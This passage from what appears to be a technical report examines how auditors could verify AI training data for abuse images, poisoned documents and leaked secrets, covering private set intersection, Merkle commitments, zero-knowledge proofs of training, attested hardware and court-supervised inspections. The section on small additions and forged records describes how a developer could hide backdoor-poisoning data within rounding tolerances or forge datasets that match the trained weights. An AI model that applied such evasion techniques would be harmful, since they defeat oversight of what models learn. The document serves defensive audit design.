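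The simpler form of escrow uses a neutral custodian. The list's owner and the developer each send their hashes to an organisation they both trust, which runs an ordinary comparison at a threshold they have agreed on. The weakness is that the custodian then holds two sensitive collections.

Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that avoids this by letting two parties find out which items their lists share without revealing the rest. As a toy example of one way to do it, suppose the list contains the hashes 4 and 9, and the corpus contains 6, 9 and 13. The two sides agree to do all their arithmetic with remainders after division by 23. The list's owner chooses a secret power, 3, and the developer chooses another, 5.

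1. The owner raises its hashes to the power of 3, which gives remainders of 18 and 16, and sends these to the developer.
2. The developer raises 18 and 16 to the power of 5, which gives 3 and 6. It shuffles these and sends them back.
3. The developer raises its own hashes, 6, 9 and 13, to the power of 5 and sends the owner the results: 2, 8 and 4.
4. The owner raises these to the power of 3, which gives 8, 6 and 18.
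5. The owner compares the two sets. Only 6 is in both, in second place among the developer's items, so the developer's second item is on the list.

This works because the order of the two powers makes no difference:

$$(h^{a})^{b} = (h^{b})^{a}$$

A hash *h* that both sides hold therefore ends up as the same number. The developer has seen only 18 and 16, and cannot work back to 4 and 9 without knowing the owner's secret power. The owner knows that the developer's second item matched, but the shuffling hides which of the owner's hashes it matched. Either side could guess the other's secret with numbers this small, so real systems use numbers large enough to make guessing infeasible.

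*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) proposes private set intersection for a related problem, helping platforms remove intimate images reported by the people shown in them. Under that proposal, only the platform learns which images matched. In an audit, a developer who alone knew the result could withhold it, so the auditor should learn at least the number of matches. The developer should learn which files matched so that it can report and remove them.

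Someone would still have to check the matched files. If Amazon had run its scan through such a protocol at the same threshold, the auditor would have received a count of about 1.1 million, some 250 times too high. The agreement must therefore require the developer to pass each matched file to an organisation permitted to view it.

### The cost of matching billions of pictures

Exact matching is practical even under private set intersection. For a dataset the size of LAION-5B, each side must do about 5.9 billion of the power calculations. If one processor core can do 10,000 a second, 100 cores would finish in under two hours. At 32 bytes for each disguised hash, the developer would send about 187 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Hashing the pictures beforehand would probably take longer.

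Near matches are much harder to find. Disguising two hashes that differ by a single bit produces two unrelated numbers, so the basic protocol finds only identical hashes. The list's owner could add every close variant of each hash, but a 96-bit hash has 4,656 variants within two bits and almost 13 trillion within ten. Adding only those within two bits would expand a list of 16.2 million hashes to about 75 billion.

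More elaborate cryptography can calculate distances between disguised hashes, but it takes far more computation. Checking 5.85 billion undisguised hashes against 16.2 million others requires 95 quadrillion comparisons, which 1,000 cores could do in about 26 hours at a billion comparisons a second each. If the cryptography made each comparison 1,000 times slower, the same job would take three years. Better search methods could avoid most of the comparisons in either case, though they may reveal some information about the hashes.

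For now, a developer and a list's owner would probably have to choose between a private protocol that misses altered copies and a custodian who sees both sets of hashes. An intermediate option would be to run the private protocol on perceptual hashes and accept only exact matches, which would still find altered copies whose hashes had not changed.

No one has published a case of either form of escrow being used on a closed training corpus. The nearest precedent is the cleaning of LAION-5B, but that corpus was an open index, and the child-protection organisations gave their lists to LAION itself. A custodian could have done the exact matching with ordinary software, so the obstacle does not seem to be mainly technical. No developer has publicly agreed to submit its data.

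### What can go wrong with a match or a clean result

The most serious weakness is that the developer decides what to submit. A protocol can prove that a set of hashes has nothing in common with the list, but the hashes may not come from the corpus that the model trained on. Showing that they do requires separate records or proofs.

An auditor can make careless omissions easier to detect by adding markers to the list, which are hashes of harmless pictures that the developer is known to have used, perhaps from a public dataset it has named. If the developer left out a random tenth of the corpus, the chance that all 50 markers would still turn up is about 0.5 per cent. Markers would not catch a developer who scanned the data first and left out only the matches, say 2,236 entries out of 5.85 billion, because every marker would still be there.

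Organisations keep adding images to their lists, so a corpus with no matches this year might have some next year. A developer could make it possible to repeat the check by keeping the hashes of everything it trained on, even after deleting the pictures. LAION's stored hashes were about a year old when it compared them with the lists, and they could still be used to check pictures that had since disappeared from the web.

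Lists can also contain errors. If someone added the hash of a common logo by mistake, every copy of the logo in the corpus would count as a match. Thiel had C3P check his early matches partly for this reason, because a harmless image among them would have led the neighbour search to more harmless images. Private set intersection makes such errors harder to notice, since neither the developer nor the auditor can inspect the list. Human reviewers would catch them if they saw the matched files and not just the count.

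A leaked list of perceptual hashes could do more damage than its owners once assumed. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* found that all the commonly used perceptual hashes reveal enough about the original images that organisations should protect the hashes almost as carefully as the images. This is a strong argument against sending the hashes to a custodian without strict security. Cryptographic hashes do not have this weakness, but they find only exact copies.

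People can also alter images deliberately to avoid a match. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* acknowledges that perceptual hashing is widely vulnerable to this, but reports no known real attack in more than a decade of use. In a web-scale corpus, ordinary cropping and editing probably cause more missed copies than deliberate evasion does.

No list contains an image that nobody has reported yet. NCMEC offers companies a list of known AI-generated abuse images as well as photographs, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*. But an image generator can produce new pictures much faster than analysts can confirm them, so such a list will always cover only a small part of the generated images that exist.

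### Classifiers for images on no list

Until recently, outsiders had almost no evidence of how well classifiers could find unlisted abuse images. In November 2026, OpenAI released such a classifier with a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model (OpenAI, 2026). NCMEC helped the company train and evaluate the classifier on material from past cases.

OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, the classifier would flag 520 and still find about 100 abusive ones, raising precision from 10 to about 19 per cent.

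At fal, an early tester that runs image and video models for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. SafetyKit, another early tester, found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The classifier has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

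The classifier's precision would probably be lower than 72 per cent on a training corpus, because abuse images are likely to be much rarer there. Suppose one in 1,000 of the pictures fal screened was abusive. If the classifier had the same error rates on LAION-5B, where the share was 2,236 in 5.85 billion, only about one in 1,000 of the pictures it flagged would be abusive. A classifier is therefore more useful for choosing which pictures experts should look at first, which is how Thiel used one, than for counting the abuse images in a corpus.

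The classifier also misses abusive images of some racial groups more often than others. Rodriguez and colleagues point to a table in the model card showing that the main signal caught 61.3 per cent of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups. The racial tags are a crude measure of appearance, and the gap might be different on other pictures. But if the classifier found no abusive images in a corpus with many pictures of Black children, that would be weaker evidence that the corpus contained none.

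Rodriguez and colleagues expect other companies' classifiers to have similar gaps, but outsiders cannot check because those companies publish no model cards. OpenAI's disclosure makes its classifier look worse than its competitors', but it is the only classifier for which an auditor can begin to interpret a clean result.

OpenAI provides the classifier free of charge to organisations it has vetted, through its own online service. A rival developer would therefore have to send OpenAI its training pictures, which few would want to do. If OpenAI had already used the classifier to clean its own corpus, an auditor who ran it again would find almost nothing, because any harmful images left would be ones the classifier had missed. The same is true of a hash list, so an audit is more informative when it uses a list or classifier that the developer has not already used.

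## Checking provenance records and proofs of training

Hash lists and classifiers can check only the files that a developer submits, so an auditor also needs evidence that the model trained on those files and no others. The weakest evidence is a written summary, which few people can verify. The strongest is a cryptographic proof, which anyone can verify, but developers cannot yet produce one for a large training run.

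### What disclosure laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. It covers the model, the sources of its data, and how the developer processed that data, including how it removed illegal content. A large company has to list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each.

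A list of domains can show that a developer collected data from a photo-sharing site, but not which pictures. If a harmful file came from an obscure site, the list would probably omit that site. The summary is more useful when it names a public dataset, because an auditor can then search that dataset, as Thiel did with LAION-5B.

The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

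The team scored the five documents against 242 criteria. The document for the Swiss model family Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 93 per cent, and the Phi-4 document got 33 per cent. Asked whether Phi-4's training used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their own summaries. A high score would show only that a developer had answered the template's questions well, not that the answers were true.

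California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers to provide a high-level summary of the training data for generative AI systems released since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 categories of information, including the data's sources, how developers cleaned it, and whether it includes personal information. The law provides no standard form and does not make any agency responsible for enforcement.

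In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect California to rely on its general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Full disclosure also increases a developer's legal exposure, so a company might reasonably prefer to risk the Californian penalty.

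xAI sued to overturn AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law during the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the policy group CAIDP, on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, expected a ruling later in the year.

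Unlike either law, a US Senate bill, the *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, is specifically about harmful content. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data. Companies that followed the framework would get protection from lawsuits over that work, unless they had acted recklessly or worse. The bill covers only data that a crawler or scraper collected, so it leaves out licensed collections and users' chats.

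This bill could bring a single abuse image to light, but only in a confidential report to NCMEC or the police. It does not provide for publication or an outside audit. According to LegiList, the bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

| | EU template | California's AB 2013 | PROACTIV bill |
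|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies to new models since August 2025 | In effect since January 2026; xAI has challenged it in court | In a Senate committee since July 2025 |
| What the public sees | Types of source, main domains, processing | High-level summary in 12 categories | Nothing |
| Who can act on a false or missing disclosure | The EU's AI Office | No designated agency; the state's attorney general can sue | Nobody, because the framework is voluntary |
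| Could one harmful item show? | Only through a named public dataset | Only through a named public dataset | Only in a confidential report |

Shen and colleagues point out that no current policy requires developers to tell people whether a particular item was in the training data. The European Parliament has called for an itemised list of copyrighted works, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). Such a list would identify individual items, but a developer is unlikely to knowingly include an abuse image on it.

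Food labels suggest that unchecked disclosures are likely to be unreliable. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples in 1994, 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. A laboratory can test the food, but most statements about training data cannot be checked without the data.

### Signing data from its source to the training run

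A signed provenance record covers individual files, so it can give an auditor much more than a summary. Everyone who handles a file computes its cryptographic hash and signs a statement about it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who made the statement and whether the file has changed since. A complete record for a photograph might develop like this:

1. The photographer signs the picture's hash, with a name and date.
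2. The crawler's operator signs the hash of the downloaded file, with the web address and the time.
3. Whoever resizes the picture signs the old hash, the new hash and the name of the program.
4. The developer signs the list of hashes that entered a training run, together with the hash of the finished weights.

Suppose a photographer signs the hash of a photo, someone resizes the photo, and a developer trains a model on the resized file. If each step was recorded, an auditor can start with the model and follow the matching hashes back to the photographer. If nobody had recorded the resizing, the auditor could not trace the resized file any further, because its hash would not match the one the photographer signed.

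Most material on the web carries no signature, so the provenance record for scraped data usually starts with the crawler. That record can show where the crawler's operator claims to have found a file, but not who made the file or whether someone altered it before the crawler collected it. If the developer runs the crawler, the auditor still has to trust the developer. A signature from an independent archive such as Common Crawl would be better evidence.

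A signature does not show that a file is harmless either. An attacker can sign a poisoned document, and a company can sign a web page that contains its own password. The records would be most useful once an auditor had found a contaminant by other means. If a poisoned document came from a particular account, the auditor could look for everything else from that account. For an abuse image, NCMEC could use the web address to identify which site to contact, which it could not do from Amazon's 2025 reports.

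### Fixing a dataset with one fingerprint

Even with signatures, a developer can leave files off the list it shows an auditor. A commitment makes this harder because the developer publishes a short fingerprint of the entire dataset, ideally before training, and cannot later present a different dataset with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint is usually the root of a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of the items in pairs until only one hash is left.

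Suppose a dataset has four items with the hashes 7, 12, 30 and 45. As a toy rule for combining a left-hand number *a* with a right-hand number *b*, take

$$H(a,b) = \text{the remainder of } 3a+5b \text{ after division by } 97$$

1. The first pair, 7 and 12, gives 81.
2. The second pair, 30 and 45, gives 315, which leaves a remainder of 24.
3. Combining 81 and 24 gives 363, which leaves a remainder of 72. This is the root, and the developer publishes it.

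If the third item's hash were 31 instead of 30, the root would be 87. With a rule this simple, anyone could find another dataset whose root is 72, so real systems use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

To show that the item with hash 30 is in the dataset, the developer reveals only 45 and 81. The auditor combines 30 with 45 to get 24, then combines 81 with 24 to get 72, which matches the published root. Each time the dataset doubles in size, the proof needs one more hash. A proof for a dataset as large as LAION-5B would need 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

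Proving that an item is absent takes extra structure. The developer can keep the hashes in ascending order, as in the example. To show that 20 is absent, the developer proves that 12 is in second place and 30 in third, which leaves no place for 20. But the auditor also needs proof that the whole list is in order, because a dishonest developer could have put 20 at the end, after 45. A sparse Merkle tree avoids this problem by giving every possible hash its own fixed place. Almost all of the places are empty, and the developer proves that 20 is absent by showing that its place is empty.

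A developer could prove that a sorted tree contains none of the 16.2 million hashes that LAION received from two child-protection organisations. The proofs would take about 34 gigabytes of data. The developer would need to know the hashes, unless the parties combined the proofs with something like private set intersection.

However, these proofs work only for exact copies. Suppose 20 is the hash of a known abuse image, and 30 is the hash of a copy with one pixel changed. If the dataset contains only the altered copy, the developer can correctly prove that 20 is absent, even though the two images look the same.

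Committing to perceptual hashes helps only a little. Two hashes that differ by one bit can be far apart in a sorted list, so the developer would need a separate proof for every close variant. There are far too many variants for this to be practical, as with private set intersection.

A commitment also does not show that the developer used the dataset. A company could publish the root of a clean dataset and train on another. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, therefore propose that developers publish a single fingerprint for the model's design, the data and the starting weights before training begins:

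$$h = H\big(H(\text{design}) \,\|\, \text{root}(\text{data}) \,\|\, \text{root}(\text{starting weights})\big)$$

where ‖ means joining the values end to end. The developer then has to prove that training from this starting point led to the finished model.

### Repeating parts of the training run

The most direct proof would be to train the model again and compare the results, but that costs as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a way to check a run by repeating only parts of it:

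1. Before training, the developer hashes every item and uses the combined result to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves the weights at regular intervals. These saved versions are called checkpoints.
3. Afterwards, it gives the auditor a transcript consisting of the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor tests about 1 per cent of the data from each segment of the run. A model usually fits the data it has just seen better than other data, so each checkpoint should show the strongest memorisation of the segment before it.
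5. The auditor retrains segments that look suspicious, and a few random ones, and compares the new weights with the reported checkpoint.

Retraining rarely gives exactly the same weights, because graphics processors (GPUs) can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. The auditor therefore accepts a segment if the mismatch is small compared with how far the weights moved:

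$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here *W*<sub>i−1</sub> and *W*<sub>i</sub> are the reported weights before and after the segment, *Ŵ*<sub>i</sub> is the auditor's retrained version, and *ε* is the tolerance.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and tested the memorisation pattern on published models with up to 1 billion. The checks exposed transcripts that joined two training runs and transcripts that contained invented checkpoints. Excluding the retraining, the checks used about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original run.

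The auditor has to see all the data and the weights, so the developer must trust the auditor to keep them secret. The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat part of the training run. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows that data in advance. This is a serious limitation because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

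### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. For training, the developer commits to the dataset and the starting weights, writes each training step as a set of equations, and proves that the finished weights satisfy them. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the data, trusting the developer or owning powerful hardware.

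Much of the work consists of proving that long sums are correct, because training is mostly matrix multiplication. A method called sumcheck lets the auditor check a sum without adding it up. Suppose the developer claims that 2 + 5 + 1 + 4 = 12. The four numbers are the values of

$$f(x,y) = 2 - x + 3y$$

when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, and the developer has already committed to *f*.

1. The developer adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and sends the result, 7 − 2*x*. The auditor checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 7 and 5, add up to 12.
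2. The auditor picks a random *x*, say 3, where 7 − 2*x* is 1. The developer sends *f*(3, *y*), which is 3*y* − 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are −1 and 2, and they add up to 1, as they should.
3. The auditor picks a random *y*, say 4, where 3*y* − 1 is 11. The developer opens its commitment at that one point, and *f*(3, 4) is indeed 11.

A developer who claimed that the sum was 13 would have to send a different line in the first step, perhaps 8 − 3*x*. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random *x* the false line almost certainly has the wrong value. The developer would then have to keep lying until the last step exposed the lie. A sum of a billion numbers takes only about 30 rounds. This basic version reveals a little about the numbers, so a zero-knowledge version disguises the values the developer sends.

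Proofs of training are quick to check but very slow to produce. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the full training of an image model with 10 million parameters. Each step, on a batch of 16 pictures, took 22 minutes to prove. The final proof was 1.36 megabytes regardless of how long the training ran, and it took a tenth of a second to check.

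Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter is easier to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such proofs for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds to compute the commitments, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. At the slowest of these speeds, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 examples would take one GPU about 29 days, or 93 if it had to recompute all the commitments at each step. The proof also would not cover the data used to train the base model.

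Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the proving time for these steps at about 1,000 times the training time, partly because a proof has to account for every intermediate number. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a single fine-tuning step involves about 2.9 terabytes of data, which the software processes one layer at a time.

A newer system is faster, at 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four GPUs. It also comes closest to what an auditor of harmful content would want, because it can link the proof to rules about the data. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the proof fails if the developer substitutes an item the rules do not allow, or uses more of some type of data than they permit. Somebody still has to decide which items the rules should allow.

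Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proving the full training of a large language model computationally impractical, so they prove the model's performance instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens.

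This does not show what data the developer used. But it could help an auditor run a membership test on a closed model, because the developer could not report a false loss or switch to another model. The auditor would still not know the test's false positive rate.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of training are possible for the largest models if the auditor checks random parts of the run instead of every calculation. The developer would publish fingerprints of intermediate results during training, and devices belonging to the auditor would record the traffic between machines. When challenged, the developer would have to prove that a chosen calculation matched both the fingerprints and the recorded traffic. The team estimates that this would slow training by 2 to 10 per cent and that a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has built the system, and the team lists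 13 unsolved problems.

### Attested hardware

Instead of proving each calculation, a developer can run the training on a chip that vouches for the software. Such chips have a protected mode in which even the machine's owner cannot read or change what is in memory. An audit could work as follows:

1. The auditor examines a training program and records its hash.
2. The developer starts the program in protected mode. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer.
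3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the two hashes.
4. The program hashes each item as it reads it. At the end it signs the Merkle root of the data together with the hash of the finished weights.

The last step is essential because the chip's attestation covers the software that was running, not the data. If the program did not record its data, the auditor would have proof that it ran as claimed but would not know what data it used.

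Until recently, this protection was available mainly on ordinary processors. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training a large model entirely inside a protected processor as often impractical. It proposes letting a fast, unprotected GPU do most of the computation while the protected processor repeats random parts of it. Newer GPUs have their own protected mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on the Blackwell generation, encryption also covers the connections between GPUs.

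The auditor has to trust the chip manufacturer, and trust that the developer, who physically possesses the machines, cannot extract the keys. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make such chips, which would be a problem for an agreement between countries that distrust one another's suppliers. They expect chips designed specifically for verification to take six to ten years.

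| Method | What the auditor relies on | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript | Statistical tests and some retraining | 124 million parameters for the full set of checks; 1 billion for the memorisation test | 1.3% of training, plus retraining |
| Zero-knowledge proof of full training | Cryptography | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes a step |
| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA fine-tuning | Cryptography | 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the ordinary step |
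| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the training program | Not established for large training runs | Not established for large training runs |

### Small additions and forged records

The most serious weakness of training transcripts is that a developer can train on a little extra data without recording it. The memorisation test cannot find this data, because the auditor does not know what to test for. Choi and colleagues simulated additions as small as 5 per cent of one segment. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy.

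A backdoor needs much less data than that. The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor would make up about 0.09 per cent of one of Choi and colleagues' segments. A difference that small could easily fall within the tolerance for rounding errors. A developer could also skip some of the declared data so that the weights moved about as far as expected. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect small additions or planted backdoors.

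Making training exactly repeatable would remove the need for a tolerance when comparing results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs. With repeatable training, even one undeclared document should make the auditor's retrained segment differ from the developer's, but the auditor has to retrain the right segment. If the developer tampered with one of 18 segments and the auditor retrained three at random, the auditor would have a one in six chance of catching it.

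Spreading the extra data out makes detection more likely. Suppose an auditor exactly repeats a random 1 per cent of training steps. If the developer hid 250 documents in 250 different steps, the auditor would have a 92 per cent chance of repeating at least one of those steps, compared with 1 per cent if the developer put all the documents into a single step. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run avoids this weakness because it covers every step.

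Another problem is that different datasets can lead to the same weights, as Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022. Each training step typically adjusts a model's weights by the average of the changes computed for the items in a batch. Suppose one item would raise a weight by 3 and another would lower it by 1, so the average change is +1. Two other items with changes of +2 and 0 would have the same average. A developer who trained on the first pair could therefore claim to have used the second.

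An exact match is much harder to find with billions of weights, but a forged record only has to match within the auditor's tolerance. A developer could use such a record to dispute a membership test, as Kong and colleagues described. Thudi's team also concluded that the finished weights cannot prove on their own that a developer has complied with requests to delete personal data.

Choi and colleagues guard against falsified records by making the order of the data depend on the hash of the whole dataset. If a developer replaces even one item in the record, the required order changes completely, and the checkpoints from the real run no longer match it. This defence has no complete mathematical proof, and it works only if the developer adopted the procedure before training, so it cannot help with the many models that already exist.

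Zero-knowledge proofs of training are also vulnerable to forgery. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that work on these proofs generally assumes the committed dataset is authentic. A developer might train one model on forbidden data, then choose permitted items that push a second model towards nearly the same weights. A proof that the second model was trained on permitted data would be correct, but the forbidden data would still have influenced that model through the choice of items.

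### Inspecting the committed data

Even a perfect proof of training shows only which data the developer used. If an attacker's documents reached the corpus through an ordinary crawl, an honest developer would commit to them, train on them and pass every check described above. The same is true of an abuse image that no filter recognised.

Auditors can do some inspection without seeing the data. In a system called ZkAudit, the developer first proves that the model was trained on the committed dataset. Auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on that dataset, with a proof that the developer carried it out correctly, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The calculation could compare the data with a hash list or search for strings that look like access keys. But it can find only what the auditor knows how to describe, and a person would still need to review any matches.

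A commitment is useful mainly because it lets an inspector check whether the files are complete. If a developer had trained on LAION-5B and removed the 2,236 matching entries before handing over the data, the inspector would calculate a different root from the published one.

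## Examining the corpus through a trusted third party

After a developer commits to a dataset, someone still has to search it, but developers rarely want to hand over their data. One solution is for the auditor to write a search program that the developer runs on the real files. The auditor then receives only the results that the developer approves.

### Querying data without receiving it

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open language models, tried this with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software. EleutherAI hosted a private dataset and played the part of the developer. An outside evaluator then examined the dataset through OpenMined's program PySyft:

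1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real dataset but none of its contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program and could approve it or ask for changes. This matters because a program that supposedly counts documents could also copy out their text.
4. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real data.
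5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary to the evaluator, without the documents.

The dataset had over 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text. It also included a private collection from the UK AI Security Institute, with many documents about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These are fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous pathogens. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, the aim was to learn whether an evaluator could find such material without being able to read the dataset directly.

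The evaluator used a keyword search called TF-IDF, which ranks a document highly if it uses the search term often and few other documents use it at all. In its usual form, the score of document *d* for term *t* is

$$\text{score}(t,d) = \text{tf}(t,d) \times \ln\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where tf is how often the term appears in the document, *N* is the number of documents and *n*<sub>t</sub> is the number that contain the term. In a dataset of 200,000, each use of a word found in only 20 documents adds 9.2 to a document's score, while each use of a word found in half of them adds 0.7.

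| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "influenza" | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

The search for "subtilis" probably did best because people write that name in fewer ways. The evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents. The percentages imply that only about 10 to 25 documents were relevant to each search, so the recall figures are rough. They are also weak evidence of how well a better search would do, because the two groups chose a simple method to test the procedure.

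### What it means to find nothing

If a search has recall *R* and the dataset contains *k* relevant documents, the chance of missing all of them is

$$(1-R)^k$$

provided that the misses are independent. The influenza search, with a recall of 0.57, would miss a single relevant document 43 per cent of the time. It would miss all three of three documents about 8 per cent of the time, and all four of four about 3 per cent of the time. An auditor who found nothing could therefore rule out four or more relevant documents with 95 per cent confidence, but not three.

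Misses are often not independent. Many of the documents the search missed were about products and reagents. If all three relevant documents came from the same supplier's catalogue, the search might well miss them together, and the chance of finding nothing could be much closer to 43 per cent than to 8.

Low precision also means that someone has to read the hits before anyone can say that nothing was there, since about four in five of the documents the influenza search returned were irrelevant. EleutherAI's own staff did this in the demonstration, but in a real audit that arrangement would let the developer decide whether its own data contained anything harmful. The work grows with the corpus. If a search returned 0.03 per cent of the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo team's deduplicated web pool, reviewers would have to read 2.9 million documents.

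EleutherAI could calculate recall only because it knew which documents were relevant. It concluded that evaluators should measure how well a search works before they run it remotely, because measuring this on hidden data is very hard.

EleutherAI also concedes that the procedure needs a better way to assure evaluators that their program ran as specified on the promised data. Otherwise, a developer could run it on a cleaned copy and return an accurate summary of the wrong dataset. A published commitment to the dataset, checked by attested hardware, would solve much of this problem.

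Remote querying has an advantage over testing the model for leaked secrets, because it can find an exact copy of a secret even if the model has not memorised it. The owner of a leaked key can put a cryptographic hash of it into the search program, which hashes every string of the right length in the corpus and looks for a match, so the developer never sees the key.

### Inspection under a court order

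A court can order a developer to give access to data that the developer would not share voluntarily. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors suing it, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, examine its training data on an offline computer in a secure room in San Francisco. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never let an outside party see this data. A federal magistrate judge adopted the agreed rules, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). In another case, a court ordered a developer to produce a dataset and had the parties file the security rules under seal, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

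The New York Times and other publishers that are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft obtained a similar inspection. Detailed rules for part of it are public in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025). They cover data that Microsoft used in the later training of OpenAI's models, so the rules for OpenAI's own data may differ:

- The publishers' lawyers and experts give five days' notice of an inspection, and five business days' notice of who will attend.
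- They work on a secured laptop and cannot bring in phones or cameras. Microsoft may watch from outside the room to prevent copying.
- They may ask for extra search software, and Microsoft may not unreasonably refuse it.
- They may write down statistics, such as the number of matches, but may not copy the data into their notes.
- They may request limited extracts for court filings. Microsoft has seven business days to supply them or object, and the judge settles any dispute that remains.
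- Only lawyers and approved experts may see the data or the notes.

The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft copied more than 10.8 million of their works. PPC Land reports that, according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts contend that OpenAI used 6.3 million of these, about 58 per cent, in training. The experts could hardly have reached that count without access to the data. For the clearest cases, the Times and the Daily News group require that 80 per cent of an article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and that the two texts share a run of 16 words. They would leave weaker matches to a jury.

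The publishers' experts also tried to extract articles from the models. With more than 250 million prompts, they obtained part of the text of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Even if all those works were among the 6.3 million, prompting would have identified fewer than 5 per cent of that group. OpenAI uses the low figure to argue that its models rarely reproduce articles. For an auditor, it also shows how much of a corpus a test of outputs can miss.

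The inspection was disrupted nearly a dozen times in its first week, and OpenAI refused to install some software and shut down searches that were already running, according to the publishers' court filing (News Plaintiffs (2026)). In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that the publishers were using. By then, the publishers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, according to *OpenAI Accidentally Deletes Data in NY Times Copyright Lawsuit*.

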